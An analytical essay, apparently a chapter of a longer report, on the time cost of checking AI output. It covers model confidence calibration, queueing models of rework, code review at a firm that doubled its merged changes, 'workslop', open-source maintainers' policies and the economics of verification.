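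Some models state their confidence more accurately than others. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some whose answers a model could only guess. Each model's score was the average squared difference between its stated probability of being right and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A model that guessed at random and reported 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question.

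Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had reported 82.7% confidence every time, it would have scored about 0.143, so its actual score shows that its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. But users can't assume that a recent model will do this, because Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test, had the worst score, at 0.367.

Users would save even more time if a tool could predict which types of task it does well, because they could then skip both the prompting and the checking on the others. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models were poor at predicting their own performance from a description of the task. Their performance also varied widely between tasks that used the same data, so a good result on one question about hospital records is weak evidence of how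 well a model will do on another. The probabilities that models gave for individual cases were poorly calibrated but more useful, because in many tasks the models were more accurate when those probabilities were closer to 0% or 100%.

A model's internal activity may also indicate its accuracy better than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal activity that was almost unrelated to the confidence they stated. Adjusting the stated confidence to match that signal improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

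## How rare rework lengthens the queue

While the official spends 300 minutes correcting one reply, new letters keep arriving. None of them takes longer to answer than usual, so the delay doesn't show up in her working hours, but the people who wrote them wait longer. Bartolucci and Vivo's *Queue & AI* (May 2026) uses queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to work out when a tool that saves time on average makes waits longer.

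### One team and one queue

In the model, tasks arrive at random, at a steady average rate, and one team handles them in order. Tasks done by hand all take roughly the same time. A task done with AI takes a fixed time to review, and if an error gets past review, the task takes more time to rework.

Utilisation is the share of time the team is busy. It equals the number of tasks arriving per hour multiplied by the average hours per task, so a team that gets one hour-long task every two hours has a utilisation of 50%. The squared coefficient of variation, CV² in Gans's model, here measures the spread of the task times. It is their variance divided by the square of their mean. For the hundred letters with a 5% error rate, that is 4,275 divided by 25², or about 6.8.

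Bartolucci and Vivo's main example uses illustrative numbers. By hand, a task takes an hour on average, with a standard deviation of about 19 minutes. This gives a squared coefficient of variation (the variance divided by the square of the mean) of 0.10. With AI, every draft takes half an hour to review, and 15% of tasks need rework, which takes about 2 hours 20 minutes on average. The mean time per task falls to 51 minutes, but the standard deviation rises to about 57 minutes and the squared coefficient of variation to 1.25.

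### Why the formula uses squared times

Felix Pollaczek and Aleksandr Khinchin worked out the average wait in a queue like this in the early 1930s. If λ is the number of tasks arriving per hour and ρ is the utilisation, the average time before the team starts on a task is

λ × (average squared task time) / (2 × (1 − ρ))

The square reflects the work already in progress when a new task arrives. Myers's *The Paradox of Residual Life* describes a queue in which five-sixths of jobs take one unit of time and one-sixth take five. The long jobs take up half of the working time, so a task that arrives while the server is busy has a 50% chance of waiting behind one. This is the same inspection paradox, with long jobs in place of Gans's long spans.

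A long task therefore adds to the wait in two ways. A new arrival is more likely to find it in progress, in proportion to its length. The arrival then waits longer for it to finish, since on average half of the task remains, as Myers shows in *The M/G/1 Queue*. Multiplying the length by half the length gives half the square of the length.

In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, the 15% of AI tasks that need rework take an average of 2 hours 50 minutes each and fill half of the team's working time. When a new task arrives while the team is busy, the task in progress has an average of 33 minutes left if the team works by hand and 57 minutes if it uses AI, even though the average AI task is nine minutes shorter.

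The new task also has to wait for everything already in line. By Little's law, the average number of tasks in line equals the arrival rate times the average wait, and those tasks take ρ times the average wait to clear. The average wait is therefore ρ times the time left on the current task, plus ρ times the average wait. Solving for the average wait gives ρ times the time left on the current task, divided by 1 − ρ. For a team that works by hand and is busy half the time, the average wait is 0.5 × 33 / 0.5, or 33 minutes.

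### A quiet team loses and a busy one gains

The table applies the formula to both ways of working.

| Tasks arriving per hour | Utilisation by hand | Utilisation with AI | Average wait by hand (hours) | Average wait with AI (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% | 21% | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 43% | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 0.76 | 76% | 65% | About 1.75 | About 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 77% | 4.95 | 3.11 |
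| 1.0 | 100% | 85% | Grows without limit | 5.42 |

A quiet team seldom has much of a queue, so most of a new task's wait is for the task in progress to finish. The tool makes that part of the wait longer. Saving nine minutes per task doesn't help much, because the team already had plenty of spare time.

A team that receives 0.9 tasks an hour and works by hand has six spare minutes an hour. When it falls behind, it catches up slowly, and new tasks keep joining the queue. The tool raises the spare time to about 14 minutes an hour, so the team clears a backlog more than twice as fast. At this rate, the faster recovery outweighs the delays from occasional long rework. The two effects balance at about 0.76 tasks an hour.

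The balance point depends on how much time the tool saves on average. If it saved a third of the time instead of 15%, with the same squared variation, waits would be shorter at every level of demand. If it saved only 1%, the balance point would move to 0.99 tasks an hour, and a team getting 0.9 would have an average wait of 9.1 hours instead of 4.95. A busy team can therefore gain a lot from a tool that saves a reasonable amount of time, but its waits can grow much longer if the tool saves hardly any.

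The effect is larger for the official's letters, because their errors are rarer and take longer to fix. Suppose one letter arrives every hour on average, so that working by hand would keep her busy half the time. With the 5% error rate, the tool cuts her average time per letter from 30 minutes to 25, but raises the average wait before she starts on a letter from 15 minutes to 70. The tool would shorten the wait only if working by hand would keep her busy more than 96% of the time.

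### Counting the task's own time

The formula measures the wait until the team starts work, but the person who sent the task cares about when it is done. Measured to completion, the harm to the quiet team in Bartolucci and Vivo's example almost disappears. With 0.5 tasks arriving an hour, the average time from arrival to the end of all work, including rework, is 1.55 hours by hand and 1.56 with AI. The 85% of tasks that need no rework are done in about 1.21 hours with AI, much sooner than they would be by hand. Averaged over all tasks, AI is slower only when between about 0.48 and 0.67 tasks arrive an hour, and never by much more than a minute.

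For the letters, the average time from arrival to completion rises from 45 minutes to 95. Even a letter that the tool gets right takes 80 minutes, because it may have to wait behind one that the tool got wrong. Whether rare rework noticeably delays other tasks therefore depends on how long the rework takes compared with an ordinary task.

### Rescuing an overloaded team

If 1.1 tasks arrive every hour and each takes an hour by hand, the team falls six minutes further behind every hour, or about four hours in a 40-hour week. Bartolucci and Vivo give two conditions for AI to stop this backlog from growing.

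To save time, review plus expected rework must take less time than doing the task by hand. For a task that takes an hour by hand, with half an hour of review and a 15% chance of rework, rework must average less than 3 hours 20 minutes when it is needed. The tool's drafting speed doesn't affect this limit.

The team must also use AI for enough of its tasks. The minimum share is the work beyond the team's capacity divided by the time AI would save if the team used it for every task. Here the excess is 0.1 hours of work per hour and the possible saving is 1.1 × 0.15, or 0.165, so the team has to use AI for more than 61% of tasks. At exactly that share, the team would have no spare time and the queue would still grow. If more than about 1.18 tasks arrived per hour, the team couldn't keep up even by using AI for all of them.

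Even when AI keeps a team's queue from growing without limit, waits can still be long. If the team getting 1.1 tasks an hour uses AI for all of them, the average wait is nearly 14 hours. A tool with the same average time per task, but with times that varied as little as those of manual work, would cut the wait to less than seven hours.

### When a backlog reduces checking

So far every draft has had the same half-hour review. In practice reviewers decide what to check, and Bartolucci and Vivo argue that a long queue changes their decisions. The earlier rule for a single output compared the time a check takes with the rework it prevents. Their version adds the delay each minute of checking causes for everyone else in the queue.

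They assume that a reviewer can glance at a draft and estimate the chance that it contains an error. A routine request suggests a low risk, while vague citations or a missing calculation suggest a higher one. She checks the draft properly only if the estimated risk is above

θ/(κK)

K is the loss that an escaped error causes, and κ measures how quickly checking reduces the risk. θ is the extra waiting that an hour of her time imposes on other tasks. When the queue is long, θ is high, so more drafts fall below the threshold and go out unchecked. She checks the rest only until the remaining risk falls to the threshold, so they also get less attention than on a quiet day.

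Bartolucci and Vivo consider a case where 0.75 tasks arrive per hour and half an hour of checking removes about 63% of the remaining risk. They then make risky drafts more common without changing the number of tasks.

| | Ordinary mix of drafts | More risky drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 0.75 hours | 1.76 hours |
| Risk above which the reviewer checks | 10.6% | 32.9% |
| Time spent checking a draft with a 30% risk | 31 minutes | None |
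| Time spent checking a draft with a 60% risk | 52 minutes | 18 minutes |

The riskier drafts need more review and rework, which lengthens the queue and makes the reviewer's time more valuable. She then ignores drafts she would previously have spent half an hour checking. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that hard cases and heavy workloads often arrive together, for example in end-of-quarter reporting or urgent legal work. When they do, the reviewer checks less even though more drafts need checking.

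The reviewer in this model checks less because she has correctly worked out that checking delays other people's tasks. She isn't being complacent, although psychologists explain similar behaviour that way.

That calculation depends on K being fixed, though. If an escaped error comes back to the same team while the queue is still long, each minute of rework delays other tasks just as a minute of checking does. If the whole loss were such rework, K would rise in proportion to θ, the two would cancel out, and the threshold wouldn't move. The model's prediction is therefore most convincing when the harm falls on somebody else, or when the team can postpone the repairs until a quieter week.

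This choice predates generative AI. In *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013) analysed how a diagnostic service should weigh the benefit of one more test against the delay to other people. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* tested rules of this kind in a laboratory and found biases in people's decisions, so real reviewers may not set their threshold at the model's optimum.

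Hospitals provide some indirect evidence. Blom, Erwander and colleagues (2015) suspected that full hospitals send some patients home too early. In *The probability of readmission within 30 days of hospital discharge*, they found that patients who left when more beds were occupied were more likely to be back within 30 days. This resembles a busy team letting through drafts that come back as rework. But the study used past records, so another feature of busy periods, such as sicker patients, could explain part of the link.

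In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) model an AI system that gives each task a risk score and passes the high-scoring ones to human experts. As in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a longer backlog raises the score a task needs before an expert sees it. But if the system becomes less reliable, the required score falls and the experts see more tasks, which at first seems to conflict with Bartolucci and Vivo's result for risky periods.

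The two models define risk differently. In Wang and Rachev's model, a less reliable system makes more mistakes at the same score. If a score of 20 used to mean a 5% chance of error and now means 15%, a task with that score needs an expert's attention more. Bartolucci and Vivo's reviewer still judges each draft correctly, and only the number of risky drafts has changed, so each one competes with more others for her time. Wang and Rachev also find a limit beyond which no threshold works. If too many tasks arrive while the system is unreliable, the experts can't maintain the safety standard without the queue growing endlessly.

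### What the model leaves out

Bartolucci and Vivo's results are theoretical, and they haven't fitted the model to workplace records. The formula is well established, but nobody knows how many real teams combine the modest time savings and lengthy rework that make waits longer. Several of the model's simplifications also affect the answer.

The model treats review and rework as one unbroken block of time, but an escaped error is usually found later, and the task then rejoins the queue. If returning tasks arrive at random, the average wait for the team getting 0.5 tasks an hour is about 0.55 hours with AI, the same as by hand, although a faulty task waits twice. Under the same assumption, the balance point drops from 0.76 tasks an hour to about 0.52. The change makes little difference to the official's letters, whose average wait falls only from 70 minutes to 66.

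Handling tasks strictly in order also makes rework more disruptive than necessary. Harchol-Balter and Scully recommend putting short jobs first or giving them their own queue in *The most common queueing theory questions asked by computer systems practitioners*. If the official put a correction aside whenever a new letter came in, new letters would wait about one minute on average instead of 70. The corrections would take longer to finish, which may be unacceptable if the wrong reply is about to cost someone money. But a team that can postpone its rework can avoid most of the delay that rework causes to other tasks.

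The model also represents the team as a single worker with the team's combined capacity. In a real team of five, one person can spend the afternoon on a correction while the other four carry on, and a new task waits only if all five are busy. But real teams often have specialists who can't replace each other. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest that AI could reduce the load on junior staff who write drafts and increase it for the senior staff who approve them.

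Whether an extra check helps can depend on which group is short of time. In *When to Screen, When to Bypass*, Lin and Zhang (2026) model a process in which AI workers produce drafts, an automated judge may screen them, and people approve everything before release. Screening helps when the human reviewers are the bottleneck, because fewer bad drafts reach them, but it can reduce total output when the AI workers are the bottleneck, by sending good drafts back for needless revision.

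In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the team also chooses at random which tasks to do with AI. A team that can keep up by hand then has the shortest average wait if it uses AI for all of its tasks or none, much as Deming's factory should inspect every part or none. If using AI for one more task shortens the wait, using it for all of them shortens it most. The all-or-none rule no longer holds if the team can tell which tasks are likely to go wrong, as the official might with her letters.

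Arrivals can also differ from the model. When tasks come in bursts, everyone waits longer. Kingman's approximation, which Harchol-Balter and Scully use to explain such delays, suggests that bursts would shrink the tool's disadvantage, although Bartolucci and Vivo expect them to increase it. The approximation adds the variation in the gaps between arrivals to the variation in task times. Bursts add the same amount to this sum with or without the tool, so the tool's higher variation matters less in comparison. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, arrivals are random and the gaps between them have a squared variation of 1. At a squared variation of 2, the balance point would fall to about 0.44 tasks an hour, and at values above about 2.9, the tool would shorten waits at every level of demand. These figures are rough because the approximation is most accurate for busy teams.

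The number of tasks may also depend on how fast the team works. Harchol-Balter and Scully explain that varied task times cause much less delay if a new task can arrive only when an old one is finished, as when a programmer picks up the next job on her own list. AI can also bring in more tasks by making drafts easy to produce. Murphy-Hill (2026) found in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* that the volume and size of AI-assisted code changes added to reviewers' burden.

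Hiring more experts can also change the demand for them. In *Diagnosis and Recovery in AI Workflows with Scarce Expert Capacity*, Zhou, Zhang and Peng (2026) model AI agents that can try to repair a failed task themselves or ask a shared expert what went wrong. When more experts are available, agents can do better by trying a repair first and asking for advice only if it fails, so the experts may spend fewer hours on diagnosis. In a simulation that used repair results for 177 software defects, their method of deciding when to ask increased the share of tasks finished on time by 3.27 percentage points compared with automatic repair alone. A manager who planned staffing from past requests would miss this change.

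### The records a workplace would need

To test the model, an organisation would have to record when each task arrived, when someone started on it, and how many minutes of human time it took. It would need the same figures for work done by hand. It would also have to link every later correction, complaint or audit, whoever handled it, to the original task, and keep recording long enough for most of the errors that checking missed to be found.

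The spread of the task times would be the hardest thing to measure, because the number of rare errors in a small trial varies by chance, which can also distort the mean. If 100 letters happened to contain three errors instead of five, the formula would predict an average wait of 36 minutes instead of 70. With seven errors, it would predict almost two hours.

Testing the claim about checking would also require recording, for each review, the size of the backlog, how risky the draft looked, and how long the reviewer spent on it. Someone would then have to audit a random sample of accepted drafts, including unchecked ones, to see whether those accepted on busy days contain more errors than drafts that looked equally risky but were accepted on quieter days.

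A trial that randomly assigns individual tasks to AI, as METR's did, can measure the time each task takes but not the effect on the queue. If AI tasks and tasks done by hand share one queue, a task done by hand can wait behind the rework on an AI task, so the average wait will be about the same for both, even if the tool has doubled it. To measure that effect, the organisation would have to assign whole teams, or whole weeks, to work with or without the tool.

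## What happened to code review when output doubled

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it is merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 changes. The records show who reviewed each change and when, but not how long anyone spent on it.

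### Reaching the target

In April 2026, ten months after the announcement, the average active developer submitted 44.3 changes, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use, and much of its code was recent, so He and colleagues regard the result as an upper bound on what other companies should expect.

To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after first using Cursor or Claude Code, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, to about 1.5 times the earlier level by April 2026. The rest of the doubling occurred across all developers at once, so it could have come from better models or from something unrelated to AI.

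Developers chose when to start using AI, so these estimates are less certain than a randomised trial's. Two stricter methods put the average gain after adoption at only 14% and 18%, and neither was clearly different from zero. The researchers think those methods understate a gain that grows with use.

Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target, since the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. They were active on about one more day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12%, and possibly zero, in older ones. This fits METR's first trial, where AI slowed down programmers working on large, mature projects.

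### Fewer comments and more silent approvals

The company as a whole handled 3.1 times as many changes as before with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The table applies the published shares to every 100 changes the company handled in early 2025. The last row overlaps with the others because many changes had both kinds of review.

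| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, yet the number that no person looked at rose ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A silent approval can follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but reviewers with twice the load are unlikely to have read everything as closely as before.

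AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more comments but went through no more rounds of revision. The 20% is an increase in elapsed time, so it can't be used as a measure of C, the checking time in the earlier formulas. A reviewer may spend ten minutes on a change whether it merges after ten hours or twelve.

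Delays were worst for the changes that people reviewed most thoroughly. Before output rose sharply, nine in ten merged changes with written human comments were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. For all merged changes, it peaked at about 66 hours and then fell because more of them skipped human review. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, reviewers check less when a queue grows, though here the company also decided to approve some changes automatically.

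### Did checking cancel the gain?

The company merged twice as many changes with one extra working day per developer, so reviewing AI-written changes very likely took less time than AI saved. But the company was no longer checking changes in the same way. Reviewers left written comments on 65 of the 310 changes in the table, or 21%. They would have had to comment on 121 to keep the earlier rate of 39%.

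Nobody recorded how long that would have taken. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites a figure from Google, where authors spend about 60 minutes of active work on a change between sending it for review and submitting it. At that rate, going from 21 changes a month to 44 would take each developer another 23 hours a month, or about three working days. The developers in this study added one day, so unless their reviews had always been much quicker than Google's, they must have spent less time on each change or on other work.

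Less checking is worthwhile only if few additional errors escape. He and colleagues used two measures, and neither showed a clear increase in escaped errors. Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all changes. Within a week of merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests that they were simply busier.

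The results are good evidence that there was no wave of obvious faults needing repair within days. But at April 2026 levels of AI use, the estimated number of bug fixes per developer was 2.6 times the earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. The extra fixes may have repaired old faults that nobody had had time for, or new ones that AI had introduced; the records don't show which. Even without bug fixes, the number of changes was still about 1.7 times the earlier number on the same estimates, so fixing new faults can't account for most of the increase.

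Reverts have other weaknesses as a measure of errors. Developers can only revert a faulty change if they notice the fault, and many would repair the change instead. The share of changes that are reverts doesn't show whether AI wrote the reverted code. Because the total number of changes grew so much, that share could fall while the number of reverts per developer rose by about 1.4 times.

The follow-up period was also short. AI-written changes became the large majority only after November 2025, and the data end in April 2026. A security hole or a design that is hard to maintain could easily go unnoticed for longer than that. The data also include no incident records, and a revert that takes a minute counts the same as one that follows a day-long outage. The study therefore provides a good deal of evidence about whether routine checking used up the gain at this company, but almost no evidence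 about whether rare, serious failures did.

### From written code to released software

The company's records stop when a change is merged, some steps before people use the software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work of more than 100,000 developers further, using public activity on the code-hosting site GitHub and Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year might have included many people whose AI use left no public trace.

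The table shows how much more the adopters did 21 to 30 weeks after they started. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types. A supervised agent writes and edits code while the developer watches. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a published version of the software.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
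| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Demirer and colleagues estimate that the combined effects of AI raised commits by 180% and releases by 30%. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because only the commit figure includes agents that work unattended. Without them, commits rose by about 145%, still far more than releases.

The 180% is also an average of individual percentages, so someone who goes from one commit a week to three counts for more than someone who goes from 100 to 150. The least active developers had by far the largest percentage gains. For the most active quarter, the three effects on commits add up to about 90%. People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. When Demirer and colleagues applied their method to Docker, a popular programming tool that doesn't use AI, they found a lasting 23% rise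 in commits.

They attribute the gap between commits and releases to human work that AI hasn't sped up, including review. They fit a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that more code is a poor substitute for human effort at the next stage. They estimate that if writing code became infinitely fast and nothing else changed, the output of the next stage would rise by only about 60%.

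The model shows that bottlenecks could produce this pattern, but nobody measured how long review took, and there are several other possible explanations. AI may write wordier code, which would inflate the line count, but Demirer and colleagues reply that wordiness can't inflate commits or releases. They also considered whether developers had begun to commit their work in smaller pieces, but the average commit didn't shrink.

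Delay is harder to rule out, because the effect on releases built up gradually and some of the code written in those 30 weeks may have been released later. Releases also vary in size. A project that publishes monthly will have the same number of releases even if each contains twice as many improvements, so a 30% rise in releases doesn't mean that only 30% more software reached users.

Human stages other than review may also matter, such as deciding what to build, testing it and finding people who want it. Demirer and colleagues found signs in app stores of the last problem, which faster code review wouldn't solve. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings for each month's new apps in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of those apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to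 86%.

### Sending the check to somebody else

A reviewer at the software company at least expected to do some checking. In other offices, the person who receives work may have assumed that the sender had already checked it. Suppose a colleague asks an AI tool for a background note and passes it to our official unread. The colleague could have checked it in 20 minutes, because he knew what he had asked for and had the sources open. The official needs 35 minutes, because she has to find the sources first. He saves 20 minutes but she spends 35, so the department loses 15 minutes overall. If he sends the note to three people who each spend 35 minutes checking it, the department loses 85 minutes.

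Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*, gave the name "workslop" to AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Their figures come from an online survey of 1,150 full-time American desk workers, which the coaching company BetterUp ran with Stanford's Social Media Lab in September 2025. Of those surveyed, 40% reported receiving workslop in the previous month. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* puts the average time lost at 1 hour 56 minutes per incident and the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee. For an organisation of 10,000 people, that comes to about $9 million a year.

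Those estimates probably overstate the damage. A BetterUp researcher told AB magazine, a publication for accountants, that the two hours were only about 20 minutes more than recipients would have spent if the sender hadn't used AI. If so, recipients would have spent roughly five-sixths of the reported time anyway, and the annual figure for the 10,000-person organisation falls from $9 million to about $1.5 million. If the sender saved more than 20 minutes by using AI, the sender and recipient together saved time.

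The 20 minutes is a guess about how long something would have taken without AI, and METR's programmers were badly wrong when they made the same kind of guess. Recipients also had to judge whether AI had produced what they received. BetterUp sells services to companies that want their staff to work together better, so it benefits if those companies take the problem seriously.

*Why People Create AI "Workslop"* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) reports that 53% of the same respondents admitted that at least some of the AI-generated work they sent to colleagues was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality. The article attributes this to managers who tell overloaded staff to use AI without saying what for. Managers also send workslop. According to Fortune (2025), 16% of respondents had received it from managers or others above them and 18% from people who report to them, while just under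 half of it passes between colleagues at the same level.

Recipients gain little when senders admit that they haven't checked a document. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI moving work to the recipient instead of removing it. One complained about colleagues who label a document as AI-generated and ask the reader to verify it, "as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!" With a label, the reader at least knows that a check is needed. Without one, recipients searched the document for signs that a person had paid attention to it, and some remained wary of everything that colleague sent afterwards. One careless document can therefore increase the effort spent checking many later ones, including those the sender wrote by hand.

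### Open-source maintainers

Colleagues can complain to each other or to a manager, but open-source maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, often receive work from strangers. A stranger can now generate a plausible change in minutes and lose nothing if it is useless, while a maintainer has to read it to find out. Stack Overflow's volunteers had the same problem with AI-written answers in 2022.

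Many projects have responded with rules. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examines the AI policies of popular projects, including PyTorch, which much AI research relies on. Disagreement over AI-written code at Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, led to a public repository called "No AI Code in Node.js Core", one of the cases cited in *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026). A ban saves maintainers from reading AI-written code only if contributors obey it or maintainers can recognise such code quickly. It also turns away good AI-written changes.

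Human review of AI-written code has become more common in public projects, the opposite of the trend at the software company. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined merged changes written by AI agents. In mid-2025, more than half of them had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for changes written by people. One possible reason for the difference is that the company had set a target for merged changes and most public projects have not.

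However, the trend depends on what counts as a review. For 40.1% of the agents' changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had assigned the agent the work, compared with 21.5% for changes written by people. Agents' changes get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues also measured the fall in unreviewed code only among accepted changes, so their figures leave out the time maintainers lose reviewing submissions they reject.

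## Whether better tools will make checking cheap

Open-source maintainers are short of reading time because AI has made code much less work to write than to check. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect the same problem across the economy. They predict that as tools approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, a growing share of output will be cheap to produce but too expensive to check.

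### One cost falls and the other doesn't

In their model, every task has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, until a machine can do almost any task for less than a worker's wage. The cost to verify is

w × t / S

where w is the price of the checker's time, S is her experience, and t is how long it takes for the truth to come out. That may be milliseconds for an error in a computer program and years for an investment. Experience reduces the cost because an expert can often foresee how something will turn out. Computing power doesn't appear in the formula.

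A firm automates a task if the machine costs less than the wage, and checks the result if checking costs less than the most it would pay for safety. These two conditions divide work into four kinds.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | "Safe industrial zone": a short piece of code | "Runaway risk zone": a corporate strategy |
| **Hard to automate** | "Human artisan zone": mending a leaking pipe | "Pure tacit zone": choosing which trainee should one day run the department |

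An AI tool can write a persuasive strategy in minutes, but nobody will know for years whether it was a good one. Catalini and colleagues think such work is dangerous because it is easy to fake. Plumbing is the opposite, since software can't fix a pipe but anyone can see whether it still drips.

Suppose there are 100 kinds of task and people can afford to check 50 of them. If tools can do 40 kinds cheaply, including 30 that people can afford to check, firms that automate whatever is cheap will leave 10 kinds unchecked. If more computing power raises the number that tools can do cheaply to 90 and nothing else changes, these firms will leave at least 40 kinds unchecked.

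Checking may also get more expensive, because people learn to check work by doing that work themselves. In the model, a checker's experience eventually settles at a level proportional to the hours she practises. If automation halves those hours, her experience halves and every check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues suggest training people on simulated cases, keeping better records of what AI agents do, and making firms liable for the harm they cause, so that firms are willing to spend more on checks. Even with these measures, Catalini and colleagues expect experts to check only samples of the output, because there won't be enough experts to check it all.

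The model contains no data, and its "cost to verify" covers more than checking time. An investment that takes an hour to review still has a high cost to verify, because the reviewer is answerable for it for years. In the earlier formulas, most of that cost would fall under K, the rework caused by an error that checking misses.

In the model, how a loss of experience affects the cost of checking also depends on pay. With fixed wages, it makes checking more expensive. But Catalini and colleagues also consider a version where experts' pay rises faster than their experience. If someone with four times the experience checks in a quarter of the time but earns eight times as much an hour, each check costs twice as much. The least experienced checker is then the cheapest, so a loss of experience would make checks cheaper, though presumably worse.

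The most important assumption is that computing power lowers the cost of producing work but not the cost of checking it. Catalini and colleagues consider AI checkers, whose cost would also fall, but argue that these would create false confidence.

### Frey's verification tax

Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the University of Oxford, doubts that AI will match even the national productivity growth of the computer boom (*AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Social Europe, 2026). US output per hour grew by roughly 3% a year during that boom, in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

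Computers sped up calculation and the search for information without changing the arithmetic or the documents people found. AI produces the text or code itself, and its mistakes can look plausible, so the person checking it needs the knowledge that the tool was supposed to replace. Frey calls the time spent checking a "verification tax".

He points to a large study of customer support, where answers were standardised and easy to judge. An AI assistant raised productivity there by about 14%. He contrasts this with the slowdown in METR's first trial. For the whole economy, he cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of people and machines working harder. By that measure, US labour productivity grew by only 0.2% in a year.

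That figure can't show that checking is the cause, because slow adoption of AI would produce the same figure. In METR's trial, checking also took too little time to explain the whole slowdown. And checking can use up much of the time AI saves without stopping growth. If it uses up half, the other half is still a gain. Frey's forecast therefore depends on how much of the saved time checking uses up, which he doesn't estimate.

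### Automated tests

Software is the easiest place to see whether tools can reduce the time people spend checking, because programmers already use automatic tests. A test runs the code and compares the result with the expected one, which takes almost no human time.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how far automated tests can replace a human reviewer. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that gives AI agents real problems from open-source projects and runs tests on their solutions. METR asked four maintainers from three of those projects to review 296 AI-written changes as they normally would, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one.

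Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the work than when the tests did.

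Some of the rejected changes worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Judged by the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 50 minutes. Judged by the maintainers' standards, it had the same chance on tasks that take a person about 8 minutes.

METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a change after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old.

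Tests can still save a reviewer time by removing the obvious failures. If an agent writes 100 changes and 60 pass the tests, the reviewer has to read 60 instead of 100 to find the 30 that are acceptable. She still has to decide whether each change solves the right problem and will be easy to maintain.

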